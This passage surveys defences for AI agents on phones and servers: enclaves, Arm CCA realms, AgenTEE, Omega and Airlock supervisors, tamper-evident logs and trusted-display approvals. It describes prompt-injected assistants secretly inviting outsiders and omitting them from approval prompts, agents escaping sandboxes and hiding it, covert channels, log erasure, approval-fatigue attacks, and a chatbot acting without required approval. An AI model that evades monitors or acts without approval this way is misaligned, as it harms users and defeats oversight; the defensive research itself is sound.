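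Keeping less data also limits the damage. Microsoft is testing an app called Context Vault. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* reports that the app offers a similar search but takes no automatic screenshots, so users add material by hand. Malware that reached the released data could read only what the user had chosen to save, but the user could not search for anything they had forgotten to add.

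### Android's protected areas for Gemini

Android's AI features also draw on personal data in the background. Magic Cue, for example, looks for information that may be useful at a given moment and suggests it. Google says in *Android's Agentic Future* that Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute or protected KVM protects the data behind such features.

Private Compute Core, Protected KVM and Private AI Compute offer different protection. Private Compute Core is a part of Android that keeps sensitive processing separate from other apps and has no direct access to the network. Android itself enforces this separation, so it does not withstand a compromised kernel. Protected KVM is a hypervisor that can run virtual machines whose memory the Android kernel cannot read, just as the Windows kernel cannot read the memory of Recall's enclave. Private AI Compute is a cloud service that runs larger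 Gemini models on protected servers, so the data leaves the phone.

Google does not specify which technology protects which data in Magic Cue, so users cannot tell how much of that data could be read by spyware in the kernel.

The release also works differently from Recall's. Google says users decide whether to share their data with an app or with Gemini through settings, permission screens or an action such as tapping a suggestion. For example, if a colleague asks in a chat when a meeting starts, Magic Cue might suggest "3 pm" from the calendar. Tapping the suggestion gives the chat app that answer but not the rest of the calendar. Hagenah's tool would get little data from a handover like this. However, Google does not explain in its post how a suggestion gets from the protected area to the screen, or what else, if anything, leaves with it.

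Google also plans to show in Android's Privacy Dashboard which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. The user could not tell from an entry for the calendar app whether the assistant had read one appointment or all of them. Google says that key parts of the security code are open source and that outside experts have audited them. This makes Google's claims easier to check than most of Apple's about exclaves.

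### Isolation and the purpose of use

Even if no malware could read the released data, the AI feature might use more of it than the task required. Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that evidence of isolation and attestation does not show whether a use of data was appropriate. An assistant inside a perfectly sealed enclave could still combine an appointment with e-mail, store a conclusion about the user or put that conclusion in a later message. Chung and Badhe point out that permission to read the calendar does not control any of these uses.

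Chung and Badhe examined public documents on four components, including Recall and AICore, the Android service that runs Google's small Gemini Nano model on the phone. They rated each on five questions, from 0 for a control that is demonstrably absent to 3 for one with thorough tests behind it:

| Question | Recall | AICore |
|---|---|---|
| Does it limit data to what the task needs? | 1: the user can exclude apps and websites | 1: it isolates each request |
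| Does it keep separate contexts apart? | 1: only the right account can open the store | 1: it isolates apps from one another |
| Does it control what it keeps? | 2: documented types of data and retention | 2: documented as not keeping requests |
| Does it control and disclose tool use and outside connections? | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Is someone accountable for changes and complaints? | 1: a privacy commitment for the feature | Undetermined |

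The first two rows support their argument. Recall's enclave and sign-in restrict who can open the archive, but the documents describe nothing that would limit a search about a work meeting to work material. If a snapshot of a medical letter matches the search, Recall may return it. AICore isolates each request and keeps nothing afterwards, but the app sending the request controls what goes into it and what happens to the answer.

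A user who deletes a snapshot would expect the recognised text and the vectors to be deleted with it, and Chung and Badhe ask for evidence that they are. Encryption protects any text or vectors that remain from outsiders, but the AI feature could still search them.

Chung and Badhe did not test any product, so the ratings describe only what the companies have published. Both work at Google, and a colleague there separately rated the same components and agreed with the first assessment on 19 of 20 items. This agreement is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because both raters used the same guide and list of sources. The results for AICore do not apply to Magic Cue or the Gemini assistant, larger systems that the audit did not cover.

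Chung and Badhe describe a way to test for inappropriate use. The tester gives a meeting assistant permission to use one calendar event, one folder and selected work messages, but not personal e-mail, where the tester has hidden a distinctive code word and a fact about medical leave. The tester has the assistant prepare for the meeting twelve times and checks its sources, its output and any record of what it retrieved. The assistant fails if the medical leave turns up, even in a paraphrase. If it never turns up, the result is inconclusive unless the tester knows which data the assistant could reach and repeats the test after updates.

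## AgenTEE and Airlock: protected virtual machines for an agent and its monitor

Hagenah's tool could collect Recall's snapshots because the program that received them was not protected from other software. Two designs from 2026 run the receiving program, here a whole AI agent, inside confidential virtual machines. AgenTEE divides the agent's parts among several of these machines, so that the phone's operating system cannot read the parts' secrets and the companies that supply them cannot read one another's. Airlock is designed for agents that may be hostile, and it runs the agent's supervisor in a separate virtual machine. Both build on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which COKEMON used to separate its security monitors.

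### Realms and the firmware that manages them

CCA adds two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. The realm world contains confidential virtual machines, which Arm calls realms. The root world contains the firmware that starts the machine and switches the processor between worlds. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) explains that this firmware maintains a table assigning each 4-kilobyte block of memory to one world, and that the hardware checks every access against the table. Software in the normal world can reach only normal memory. The secure world and the realm world can each reach normal memory and their own, but not each other's. An attacker who breaks into a phone's secure world through a faulty trusted application therefore cannot read a realm's memory.

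A small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), rather than the table, separates realms from one another by controlling their page tables. The RMM has about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 for the hypervisor, which a realm no longer has to trust. Because the RMM is firmware, researchers can change the isolation rules without new hardware, and the designs below depend on such changes.

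The normal operating system and its hypervisor, together called the host, still manage the machine's resources. To give a realm more memory, the host hands a block over to the realm world and loses access to it. The host then calls the RMM to add the block to the realm. The RMM checks that the block has been handed over and that no other realm is using it. The host also controls when each realm runs and usually operates the disk and the network card, so it can slow a realm down or stop it.

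For attestation, the RMM computes a fingerprint of a realm's configuration and initial memory contents when the realm starts. Further measurements can record what the realm loads afterwards. The RMM signs these values in an attestation token.

In standard CCA, any memory a realm shares is also visible to the host, so two realms have to encrypt the data they exchange. CAEC changes the RMM to let realms share a region that neither the host nor any other realm can access. In tests, this cut the processor cycles needed for communication by a factor of up to 209. Before sharing memory, the realms check each other's attestation, because a hostile realm could otherwise pose as the expected partner or offer a fake region.

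### AgenTEE: separate machines for the agent, model and applications

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (April 2026), in *AgenTEE*, use these shared regions to connect the parts of an agent that runs on a phone. They assume that different companies supply the agent's runtime, the model and the applications it uses, and that none of these companies trusts the others or the phone's operating system. Each part gets its own realm:

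| Realm | What it protects | What could go wrong without protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime | Standing instructions, decision logic, rules for tools and memory | An attacker who has read the instructions can write prompt injections that fit them |
| Model | Weights, and a cache of intermediate results from the conversation | A competitor could copy the weights, or an attacker could reconstruct the standing instructions from the cache |
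| Third-party application | Keys, passwords and internal logic | A thief could use the keys to access the user's account |

The model's realm also has to protect public weights from changes. Abdollahi and colleagues cite work in which removing a single critical parameter caused a catastrophic loss of quality. An attacker who alters the cache could also steer the model without changing any visible text.

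The phone first loads a public image containing no secrets into each realm. The realm then opens an encrypted connection to its owner and presents its attestation token. If the fingerprint is correct, the owner sends the model, prompt or code over that connection. A compromised host could start a modified image, but the owner would refuse to send it anything.

The running agent writes its prompts to the region it shares with the model and reads the replies there. A 184-line Python module divides each shared region into several channels, each carrying messages in one direction at a time. If the meeting assistant ran this way, the runtime could send the transcript to the model, receive a tool call and pass it to the calendar application without the host reading or changing any of this data.

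However, the user's request enters through an ordinary app in the normal world. AgenTEE assumes that users trust their phone's operating system and excludes cases where they don't. A compromised Android kernel could alter the request before it reached the agent and copy the microphone's audio. AgenTEE thus protects the companies' trade secrets more than the user's privacy. It also doesn't stop an instruction planted in the meeting invitation, which would pass through the protected channels like any other text.

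No CCA processor was commercially available, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested AgenTEE using *OpenCCA* (Bertschi and Shinde, 2025), a framework for running CCA software on an ordinary board with an older Arm processor. They built a chatbot and a travel planner and ran each with two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. They measured the agent's median wait for an answer over nine queries, with the agent and model running in separate realms, in separate ordinary virtual machines, and as separate ordinary processes.

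The chatbot with GPT-2 Medium waited 93.45 seconds when both parts were ordinary processes, 96.29 in ordinary virtual machines and 98.25 in realms. The wait was 5.14% longer in realms than in ordinary processes, the largest such increase in the test, so the paper reports an overhead of less than 5.15%. More than half of the increase comes from using virtual machines, whether protected or not. The time spent inside the model alone rose by 6.57% in the same comparison.

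The test covered only the exchange between agent and model, not tool calls, third-party applications or the time to start and attest the realms. Answers took between one and a half and eight minutes because the realms could not use an accelerator. On a faster device, the model would take less time, so any fixed delay from passing messages between realms would make up a larger share of the total. Arm is preparing an extension that would let a realm use a graphics processor securely.

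### Why the supervisor needs its own machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a design for cloud servers that also supervises what its agents do. Omega runs many agents in a single confidential virtual machine, because a separate one for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start and AMD's technology allows only around 500 per server. AMD's processors can divide such a machine into privilege levels. In Omega, the agents run at the lowest level, the software that manages them runs at the next level up, and a small trusted monitor runs at the highest. A policy engine outside the agents checks every tool call and every message between agents against rules such as "buy at most one item". In tests with planted instructions, between 90% and 100% of attacks succeeded without the rules and none succeeded with them. However, the team had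 written rules to suit each type of attack, and for one type they relied on the user to refuse the action. The prototype also ran without the privilege levels, so the results show that the rules can block bad tool calls, but not that they would still work if an agent broke out of its sandbox.

Airlock is designed for an agent that has broken out of its container, a group of processes that the kernel separates from others. It adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and restricting agents. An OpenShell user specifies which network destinations and files an agent may access and supplies any passwords or keys it needs. OpenShell's supervisor enforces the network rules and holds the keys. The agent shares its container with a small program called the broker, which intercepts the agent's network calls and forwards them to the supervisor. The supervisor typically runs in another container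 on the same kernel.

An agent that takes over the kernel it shares with its supervisor can change the supervisor's rules, copy its keys and rewrite its log. Agents have already escaped from software sandboxes during training, and some have concealed what they did. Running the agent and supervisor in one confidential virtual machine would protect them from the host, but they would still share a kernel.

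*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) uses two realms, which are protected virtual machines. The agent's machine contains the agent, its tools and the broker. The Airlock machine contains the supervisor, the keys, the policies and the log. The design assumes that an attacker may control everything in the agent's machine, including its kernel, and that the host may be helping the attacker.

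If the agent's machine could share memory with the host, the agent could send data out through the host and bypass the supervisor. Ordinary attestation would not reveal this, because it covers only the software a realm starts with, not the channels it uses later or any new code the agent may write and run after the measurement. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the channel problem with MICA, a modified RMM that enforces and attests a list of permitted channels for each realm.

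In Airlock, each machine's MICA policy identifies the other by its fingerprint, and both policies forbid the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. The RMM checks that the policies agree. It then gives the two machines a private shared region and removes any memory the agent's machine already shared with the host. Nobody can change the policies afterwards, and they become part of the attestation evidence. MICA adds 7% to the trusted code. Uploading a policy takes about 1.5 seconds, and attesting two realms together takes about a quarter of a second.

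The agent's machine is left with two devices for external input and output, one for files and one for network connections. Their drivers run in the agent's machine, but the programs that carry out the drivers' requests run in the Airlock machine.

### One file request

Suppose the assistant wants to read the transcript of last week's meeting. The request passes through these steps:

1. The kernel in the agent's machine checks the path against rules that the broker has set. A hostile kernel can skip this check.
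2. The file driver writes the request into the shared region, along with space for a reply, and signals the Airlock machine.
3. The file service in the Airlock machine looks up the path within the one directory that it offers to the agent's machine. It doesn't follow links that lead outside.
4. The policy engine decides whether the sender may read the file. It refuses any sender for whom it has no rules.
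5. If the engine allows the request, the file service reads the transcript from the disk, puts it in the shared region and signals back.
6. The engine sends a record of its decision to the log. The request doesn't wait for this.

Airlock supplies the engine's basic rules for the system processes in the agent's machine and for the agent's account. The user's policy can narrow the rules for the agent's account but not widen them.

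The engine relies on the kernel in the agent's machine to identify which account sent a request, and a hostile kernel can falsify this information. It could presumably label the agent's request as coming from a system process to avoid the user's narrower rules. The basic rules would still apply, so the damage would depend on how much they let system processes read.

The Airlock machine can also observe only the data that crosses the shared region. For speed, the kernel in the agent's machine caches files it has read and batches small changes before sending them. Once the transcript is in the memory of the agent's machine, the file rules no longer control who reads it there.

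### One network request

To enter the meeting's decisions in an online calendar, the assistant has to connect to the calendar service. The broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the destination and the type of web request, such as fetching or submitting data, against the user's network policy. If the policy allows the connection, the Airlock machine records it in a log outside the device. The supervisor then opens the connection through the Airlock machine's own network card and relays the data.

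The assistant has only a dummy key to the calendar account, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests to the approved service. A planted instruction that makes the assistant send its key to a stranger would therefore reveal only the dummy. If the assistant reached the network without going through the Airlock machine, it would still have no working keys. A service could expose the real key by repeating the request's headers in its reply, which the supervisor would pass back to the assistant. To reduce this risk, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest public-key credentials or keys that work only for a particular connection.

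A hostile agent can also replace the broker and invent requests, but the supervisor checks these requests like any others. The Airlock machine accepts no incoming connections from the agent's machine. Its supervisor connects to the broker instead, so the agent can't contact other programs in the Airlock machine.

None of these checks would stop the assistant from adding an outsider to the calendar entry. The calendar service is an approved destination, and adding a guest probably uses the same type of request as adding a meeting, so the supervisor would supply the real key and send the entry. Airlock's guarantees do not cover the misuse of authorised services or the intent behind permitted actions.

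### A log that an attacker cannot quietly rewrite

Airlock keeps a tamper-evident log of the policies in force, the decisions on file requests, the connections the agent requested and the connections that left the device. Each record contains a fingerprint of the record before it, so an auditor can detect if one is later changed or removed.

An attacker who took over the Airlock machine could still alter a record and recompute all the later fingerprints. Airlock therefore sends its records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. By default, Airlock sends a batch every two seconds, and it keeps the signed receipts. The chain begins with the Airlock machine's attestation token, which is tied to the key that Airlock uses to write to the ledger, so the auditor can check both the records and the software that wrote them.

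The meeting-recording mediator described earlier needed a way to show an auditor that entries were missing from the end of its log. Airlock writes a record at least every ten seconds, even when the agent is idle, so a longer gap shows that the log has stopped. Omega stores its log on an untrusted disk and adds a number from a trusted counter to each entry, which reveals whether someone has restored an older copy.

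Anything an attacker adds after taking over the Airlock machine is worthless as evidence. The attacker can also erase records from the last few seconds that have not yet reached the ledger. These may include file accesses, unencrypted web requests and lookups of internet addresses, but not new encrypted web connections, because each of those has to wait until its record is in the ledger.

The log, called the agent ledger, also leaves out some detail. It records the creation, renaming and deletion of files separately, but summarises all the reads and writes to an open file in a single record. A ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes, so in a busy period some records appear only as a count. For network traffic, the log stores details such as destinations but not the content. After the meeting, an auditor could see that the assistant had connected to the calendar service, but not that it had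 invited an outsider.

### What the separation costs

The two machines have to signal each other whenever there is data to collect. If the host passes the signals along, the processor has to leave one realm, run the host and enter the other. Airlock's modified RMM delivers the signals directly. In a test of 50,000 exchanges, this cut the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

For network connections, the effect depends on message size. A 64-byte message and its reply took 30.9 microseconds between the two machines, compared with 35.3 between two programs in a single machine. At 256 kilobytes, the exchange took 374.5 microseconds between the two machines, compared with 171.8 in a single machine. Throughput for continuous data fell by 51 to 70%, to between 4.1 and 13.5 gigabits per second. Even the slowest rate would carry the 19-megabyte recording of the meeting in less than a twentieth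 of a second.

For files, the cost depends on whether the data has to reach the disk:

| Access pattern | Change compared with direct use of the disk |
|---|---|
| Reads of data already in memory | Less than 1% |
| Writes that stay in memory for now | No measurable difference |
| Reads directly from the disk | Throughput 3–6% lower |
| Writes directly to the disk, 1 megabyte each | Throughput 10% lower |
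| Writes directly to the disk, 4 kilobytes each | Throughput 13% lower, delay 14% longer |
| Small writes with a wait for confirmation after each one | Throughput 35% lower, delay 2.5 times as long |

Programs such as databases use the last pattern to avoid losing data in a power cut. Airlock's summary reports a file-system performance loss of under 15%, but that figure excludes this pattern.

The team also ran OpenClaw, one of the agents that Pirch and colleagues had examined, on twelve everyday tasks, six times each. Airlock raised the average time per task from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work, such as running commands and opening files, took 33% longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for a model on OpenAI's servers. The log raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mostly because of the wait before each new encrypted connection, which averaged 259 milliseconds. The totals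 are somewhat noisy because the agent takes a varying number of steps. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% sooner on Airlock, where the agent happened to need fewer steps. The team did not check whether the agent had completed the tasks correctly.

All these timings come from a development board that only approximates a CCA processor. The board lacks the hardware that checks each memory access, so *OpenCCA* imitates the realm world in software. The team used an emulator to check that Airlock worked correctly, but the emulator models CCA's extensions and not their speed, so no test has combined real isolation with realistic timing. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware, partly because newer chips could deliver signals from the disk and network card without involving the host. They write that no commercial CCA processor was available for their tests, but they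 also name Nvidia's Vera and Microsoft's Cobalt as CCA-capable.

### What the two machines leave exposed

The Airlock machine has to be correct, but its trusted computing base includes a complete Linux kernel as well as the supervisor, the policy engines, the file and network services and the log. This is too much software to meet Anderson's third requirement, that someone can check the whole mechanism. A hostile agent can attack the machine only through a flaw in the code that handles the agent's file and network requests. The two services that receive these requests added about 3,400 lines.

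The team also suggests moving the checks to a separate processor on the network card, which Nvidia is pursuing in a design called Sentry.

An agent working with a hostile host could still secretly pass it information. The agent's machine contacts the host when it reads the settings of its virtual devices, and the agent could encode information in these accesses or their timing. It could also use shared hardware such as the processor's caches. MICA excludes timing and hardware channels from its guarantees too. On current chips, the host can see that the two machines are signalling each other, but not what the signals mean. Hiding the signalling would require a newer type of interrupt controller.

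CCA also does not protect files on the disk. A hostile host might read them or restore an old version while the Airlock machine is off. The team tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that encrypts data and detects old versions. On the development board, this slowed reading in large blocks from 112 to 14 megabytes per second. Most of this loss should disappear on phones and servers, which have encryption hardware that the board lacks.

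AgenTEE, Omega and Airlock all exclude physical attacks. In 2025, researchers published several such attacks on confidential computing in servers, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each requires someone to place an inexpensive circuit between the processor and its memory chips. The researchers undermined memory encryption on Intel and AMD systems, and in some cases recovered attestation keys. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one, so the owner of a model or agent would send it secrets. The attacks did not target CCA.

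The importance of this exclusion depends on the attacker. Spyware that arrives over the internet cannot attach a circuit to a phone's memory, so the exclusion matters little to a user worried about spyware. But AgenTEE is also meant to protect a company's model on devices that "malicious users" may control, and those users have physical access to the phone. Phone memory is usually much harder to reach than the removable modules in a server, which makes such an attack more difficult but not impossible.

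### Adding a microphone

Airlock mediates files and network connections but not sensors. Android would therefore still control the phone's microphone, and the meeting assistant would have no direct access to it. A recording app in Android could save the audio as a file, which the Airlock machine could then release to the assistant. The file policy would control whether the assistant received the recording, but a compromised Android kernel could already have copied it.

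It would be better to give the Airlock machine direct control of the microphone, as it already has of its network card. The agent's machine would get a third virtual device and its driver, while the program that operates the real microphone would run in the Airlock machine. That program could act as the mediator in the earlier recording example, and the audio would use a tiny fraction of the shared region's capacity.

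CCA would also have to block the host's access to the microphone's controls and to the audio on its way to the Airlock machine. Arm has specified an extension for assigning devices to realms in this way. The board used in Airlock's tests lacks this extension, so the host could have interfered with the network card.

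## Approving an agent's request on a display the agent cannot alter

Airlock would let the meeting assistant add an outsider to the calendar entry. The user could stop this if a prompt listed the guests before the entry went out. But many agents write their own approval prompts, and an agent following a planted instruction can omit the extra guest from the list.

Banks and makers of cryptocurrency wallets have a similar problem with malware on their customers' computers. Their solution, which engineers call "what you see is what you sign", displays the action on a component that the attacker cannot change, so the user approves exactly what the system will carry out.

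### Hardware wallets and bank signing devices

A hardware wallet is a device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. The user's computer prepares a payment and sends it to the wallet, which shows the amount and the recipient on its own screen. If the user presses the wallet's button, the wallet signs the payment. Malware on the computer can change the recipient before the payment reaches the wallet, but the wallet's screen then shows the changed recipient. Changing the recipient after the wallet has signed makes the signature invalid.

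Some banks give customers signing devices that work in a similar way. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that European rules for remote payments follow the same principle. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the approval code must stop working if either changes.

*I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell et al., 2026) examines which devices could be used to approve an AI agent's actions. It proves that approval cannot be secure if everything the user sees and sends passes through a computer that the agent controls, because the agent can read the request, work out what the user would send to approve it, and send that itself. The proof assumes that the user and the service share no secret in advance, but a password would not help for long because the user would have to type it on the same computer.

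The user therefore needs something outside the agent's reach. Breckenridge and colleagues compare several candidates:

| Device or method | Display the agent cannot imitate | Input that software cannot operate | Evidence that the key is in a genuine device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a signing device that banks issue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ledger Nano X, a hardware wallet | Yes | Yes | Yes |
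| FIDO2 security key, a login device without a screen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Countersign, the team's own phone app | Yes, if the operating system is intact | Yes | Yes |
| Code sent by text message or e-mail | No | No | No |

A button that only a person can press, like the one on a security key, is not enough to secure an approval, because the computer can display one payment while the key signs another.

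A wallet's owner can also defeat the purpose of the approval by giving the agent the owner's recovery phrase, from which Ledger wallets can derive their keys. The agent can then sign without the owner's approval. A signature proves that a person approved something only if the key never leaves the wallet. Ledger's hardware supports such keys, but someone would have to write an app to use them for approvals.

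### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation puts a similar display on the phone itself. Google (2018) introduced this optional feature with Android 9 and first offered it on the Pixel 3. Google suggested uses such as controlling an insulin pump.

In Android's *Protected Confirmation*, an app supplies a short text, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. Software in the trusted execution environment (TEE) displays the text, and the user double-presses a button to confirm. The software then creates a token for that exact text. The phone's key-management software, also in the TEE, signs the text with a key that it may use only with such a token. The app sends the signed text to the bank, which checks the signature.

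The design is meant to withstand a compromised Android kernel. Android's *Protected confirmation implementation* forbids any component that the kernel can control from sending a signal on the wire to a physical confirmation button, so malware cannot fake a press. However, Android's developer guide tells developers not to assume that the displayed text stays confidential.

The signature proves that the user agreed to a particular text. This is enough if the bank carries out the payment described in the text. But if an AI agent supplies a sentence for the user to confirm and then makes a separate tool call, the signature doesn't prove that the user approved the call, because nothing ties the sentence to it.

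The feature's present status is unclear. In *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, a change to Android's code, Johnson justifies retiring it because each manufacturer had to maintain a lot of its own display code in the TEE and few app developers used the feature. A later change undid this as an "inadvertent partial deprecation"; OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* is a copy of that change. Android's *ConfirmationPrompt* still documents the programming interface but notes that the necessary hardware may not be available. Breckenridge and colleagues treat the feature as deprecated and would like it to return, because Countersign has to rely on the operating system to protect its approval screen.

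### When the agent describes its own action

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the principle behind signing devices to agents that run commands on a computer, and identifies two complications. First, the agent under attack writes the summary that the user reads, whereas in a hardware wallet the trusted device writes it. Second, a person may not be able to read the real action. A payment consists of an amount and a recipient, but an agent's command may contain an encoded string that downloads and runs a program. In Weng's example, the agent describes such a command as applying "the recommended editor settings".

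Weng proposes a mediator outside the agent that intercepts every action before it runs. The mediator removes padding from a command, decodes any hidden parts and reads any script the command would start. It then looks for specific dangers, such as contacting the network, reading passwords or deleting files irreversibly. It also tracks where files came from, so it can warn the user when the agent tries to run something it downloaded earlier.

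The user sees the mediator's findings, with the agent's description marked as untrusted. If the mediator cannot determine what an action does, it labels the action "uninspectable" and still asks the user for approval. When the user approves, the mediator computes a fingerprint of the action and blocks any action with a different fingerprint.

The prototype, about 500 lines of Python, analyses commands, writes the prompts and checks the fingerprints, but it does not intercept a real agent's actions or provide a protected screen. Weng assumes that other components do both. An isolated mediator with its own trusted path could perform both functions.

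Weng tested the prototype on 22 attacks. It explained 17 and labelled the other five uninspectable. A user who relied on the agent's descriptions would have approved all 22. Because Weng wrote both the prototype and the attacks, the evaluation also used two collections by other people: GTFOBins, which lists ways to abuse ordinary Unix programs, and tldr-pages, which gives examples of normal use.

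| Result | 1,330 abuses from GTFOBins | 28,798 normal commands from tldr-pages |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Prompt saying "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |

An agent that ran fifty of the normal commands would interrupt its user about 48 times. The "uninspectable" label would not help the user much, because it was more common on normal commands than on abuses. This is partly because the abuses all use well-known programs, while the normal commands include thousands of rarer ones.

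The mediator lets programs on a trusted list run without a prompt if it finds nothing dangerous. Most normal commands labeled "uninspectable" got that label only because their program was not on the list. Adding programs would reduce the prompts, but all 133 abuses that passed without a prompt used programs already on the list. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the commands can choose how to balance prompts against missed abuses but cannot avoid the trade-off.

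### Two prompts for the meeting

A calendar request is easier to display than a Unix command because it has named fields. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway for such requests that runs on a separate machine and holds the credentials for the user's services. It converts each tool call to a standard form, writes an approval card from the result and stores the call. If the user approves, a key on the user's phone signs a fingerprint of the call, and the gateway carries out the stored version, so the agent cannot substitute another call afterwards.

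For the meeting, the agent's prompt and the gateway's card might look like this:

| | Prompt written by the hijacked assistant | Card derived from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Save today's decisions in your calendar | Create calendar entry and send invitations |
| Guests | Not mentioned | anna@company.example, notes@outside.example (first invitation to this address) |
| Content | A short summary | "Budget approved: …" (900 characters, tap to read all) |
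| Reason | You asked me to record the decisions | Assistant's explanation, not verified: "You asked me to record the decisions" |

The assistant's prompt may be accurate, but it omits the guest. To write a card that lists the guests, Airlock's supervisor would have to parse the calendar service's requests well enough to find them.

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers in a similar case, in which an agent tried to e-mail a report to the user's boss and secretly copy in a stranger. All 15 approved the request when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% of the requests when shown the descriptions and 98% when shown the cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests shown on the cards, or about 2% if refusals caused by placeholder text in the test messages are excluded. Some agents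 already use language models as approvers, so the result is useful in practice, but it does not show how people would respond.

A small display cannot show everything on the card. The first three rows of the next table come from the signed microphone request in the earlier recording example, and the others from the calendar request:

| Field | What a small trusted display can show |
|---|---|
| Sensor | "Microphone", in full |
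| Duration | "10 minutes", in full |
| Recipient of the audio | A name that the mediator has stored for the recipient's public key, since the key itself means nothing to a person |
| Guests | A few complete addresses; more would need scrolling |
| Text of the entry | The beginning and the length |
| Purpose | Nothing reliable, because the request contains only what the agent claims |

In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, a display that showed only the payee and the amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for the full card. The simulated user could not object to an extra recipient or a changed message that the display left out.

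A field can mislead the user even when it fits on the display. An address can contain invisible characters or letters that resemble others, and a long run of blank characters can push the important part off the screen. The gateway marks unusual characters, shortens long runs of blanks and lists every recipient in the card's title. A mediator with a two-line display would need similar rules, and should refuse a request that it cannot display properly.

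### How agents ask and how users answer

For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode and Codex all relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that required a permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they could not set any permissions for the browser.

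The main alternative to approval prompts was automatic review by a language model, often with little explanation. In one test, the Claude chatbot created an e-mail draft without asking, although the testers had set it to "Needs approval". Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request.

People stop reading prompts they see frequently, an effect called habituation. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research that people overwhelmed by prompts tend to ignore warnings or grant too many permissions, but they did not measure this effect for AI agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also warns that users will start to approve requests by reflex, but it presents no study of its own.

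Kodathala and colleagues modelled approval fatigue by assuming each prompt makes the user more likely to approve the next one. With no prompts, attacks succeeded in 62% of simulated sessions. Prompting for every action reduced this to 35%, and prompting only for amounts and new payees reduced it to 31%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded under the narrower policy used actions that needed no approval. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation cannot show which is best for real users.

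A hijacked agent can also wear the user down on purpose by sending request after request. Of the seven approval mechanisms in common agent software that Kodathala and colleagues could test for this, none limited the number of requests. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. In simulations, these and similar limits cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 45% and 60%.

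### Fewer and narrower approvals

A designer can reserve approval prompts for consequential actions. An appointment without guests affects only the user's calendar and is easy to delete, so the assistant could create it without asking. But an invitation to an outsider reveals information that the user cannot take back, so it should need approval. The mediator has to distinguish the two by the request itself, because a hijacked agent would describe the invitation as harmless.

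Letting one approval cover several actions within fixed limits also reduces prompts. For the meeting, the user could approve the microphone once, for ten minutes, with the audio going only to the phone's speech-to-text program. The assistant could then pause and resume the recording without asking again. The time limit also ends the permission if the user forgets about it, which is useful because permissions can be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke an agent's access to a folder in an existing session, and only six of the 21 research proposals they surveyed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

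The gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues offers similar grants. When the user ticks "allow similar", the grant fixes the recipients, accounts and files, and lets only a capped amount or a limited piece of text vary. It also has an expiry time and a maximum number of uses.

A grant makes the first approval more important. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an agent that later tried to redirect an approved action to someone else. For a user who reads the card but sometimes misses a changed recipient, grants reduced the attack's success rate from 20% to zero. For a careless user, who approves 30% of requests without reading them, grants raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

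### What the hardware adds

A trusted display and a protected button stop software from forging the prompt or answering it. On an ordinary phone, an attacker who controls the kernel can change the prompt and fake a tap on the touchscreen. Software cannot fake a fingerprint if the sensor reports directly to secure hardware, but as Breckenridge and colleagues point out, that hardware does not receive what was on the screen. The attacker could therefore display a harmless request while the user's fingerprint approves a different one. The hardware can also sign the approval so that a bank or an auditor can check it later.

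Experiments have not yet measured this advantage for AI agents. Kodathala and colleagues found no benefit from approving requests on a separate phone instead of in a trusted prompt on the agent's own computer, but none of their simulated attackers tampered with the computer's screen, which is the attack a separate display would protect against. The argument for separate hardware is based on attacks such as those by the Predator spyware, which has altered what an iPhone displays.

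Hardware cannot make the user understand the prompt. Weng and Breckenridge and colleagues do not guarantee that users will understand it, and Kodathala and colleagues tested only simulated users and language models. A person who sees notes@outside.example on a secure display may assume that it belongs to a colleague's note-taking service and press the button.

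## Access paths that no monitor checks

An approval prompt on a trusted display protects the user only if the agent cannot act without triggering it. Anderson's first requirement, that every access must pass through the monitor, matters as much for a hardware mediator as for a software one. The measurements so far come from software, but they are relevant to hardware because a mediator in a coprocessor or a protected virtual machine receives only the requests that its wiring or memory settings send to it. Isolation stops an attacker from changing the mediator's check but does not block paths that bypass it.

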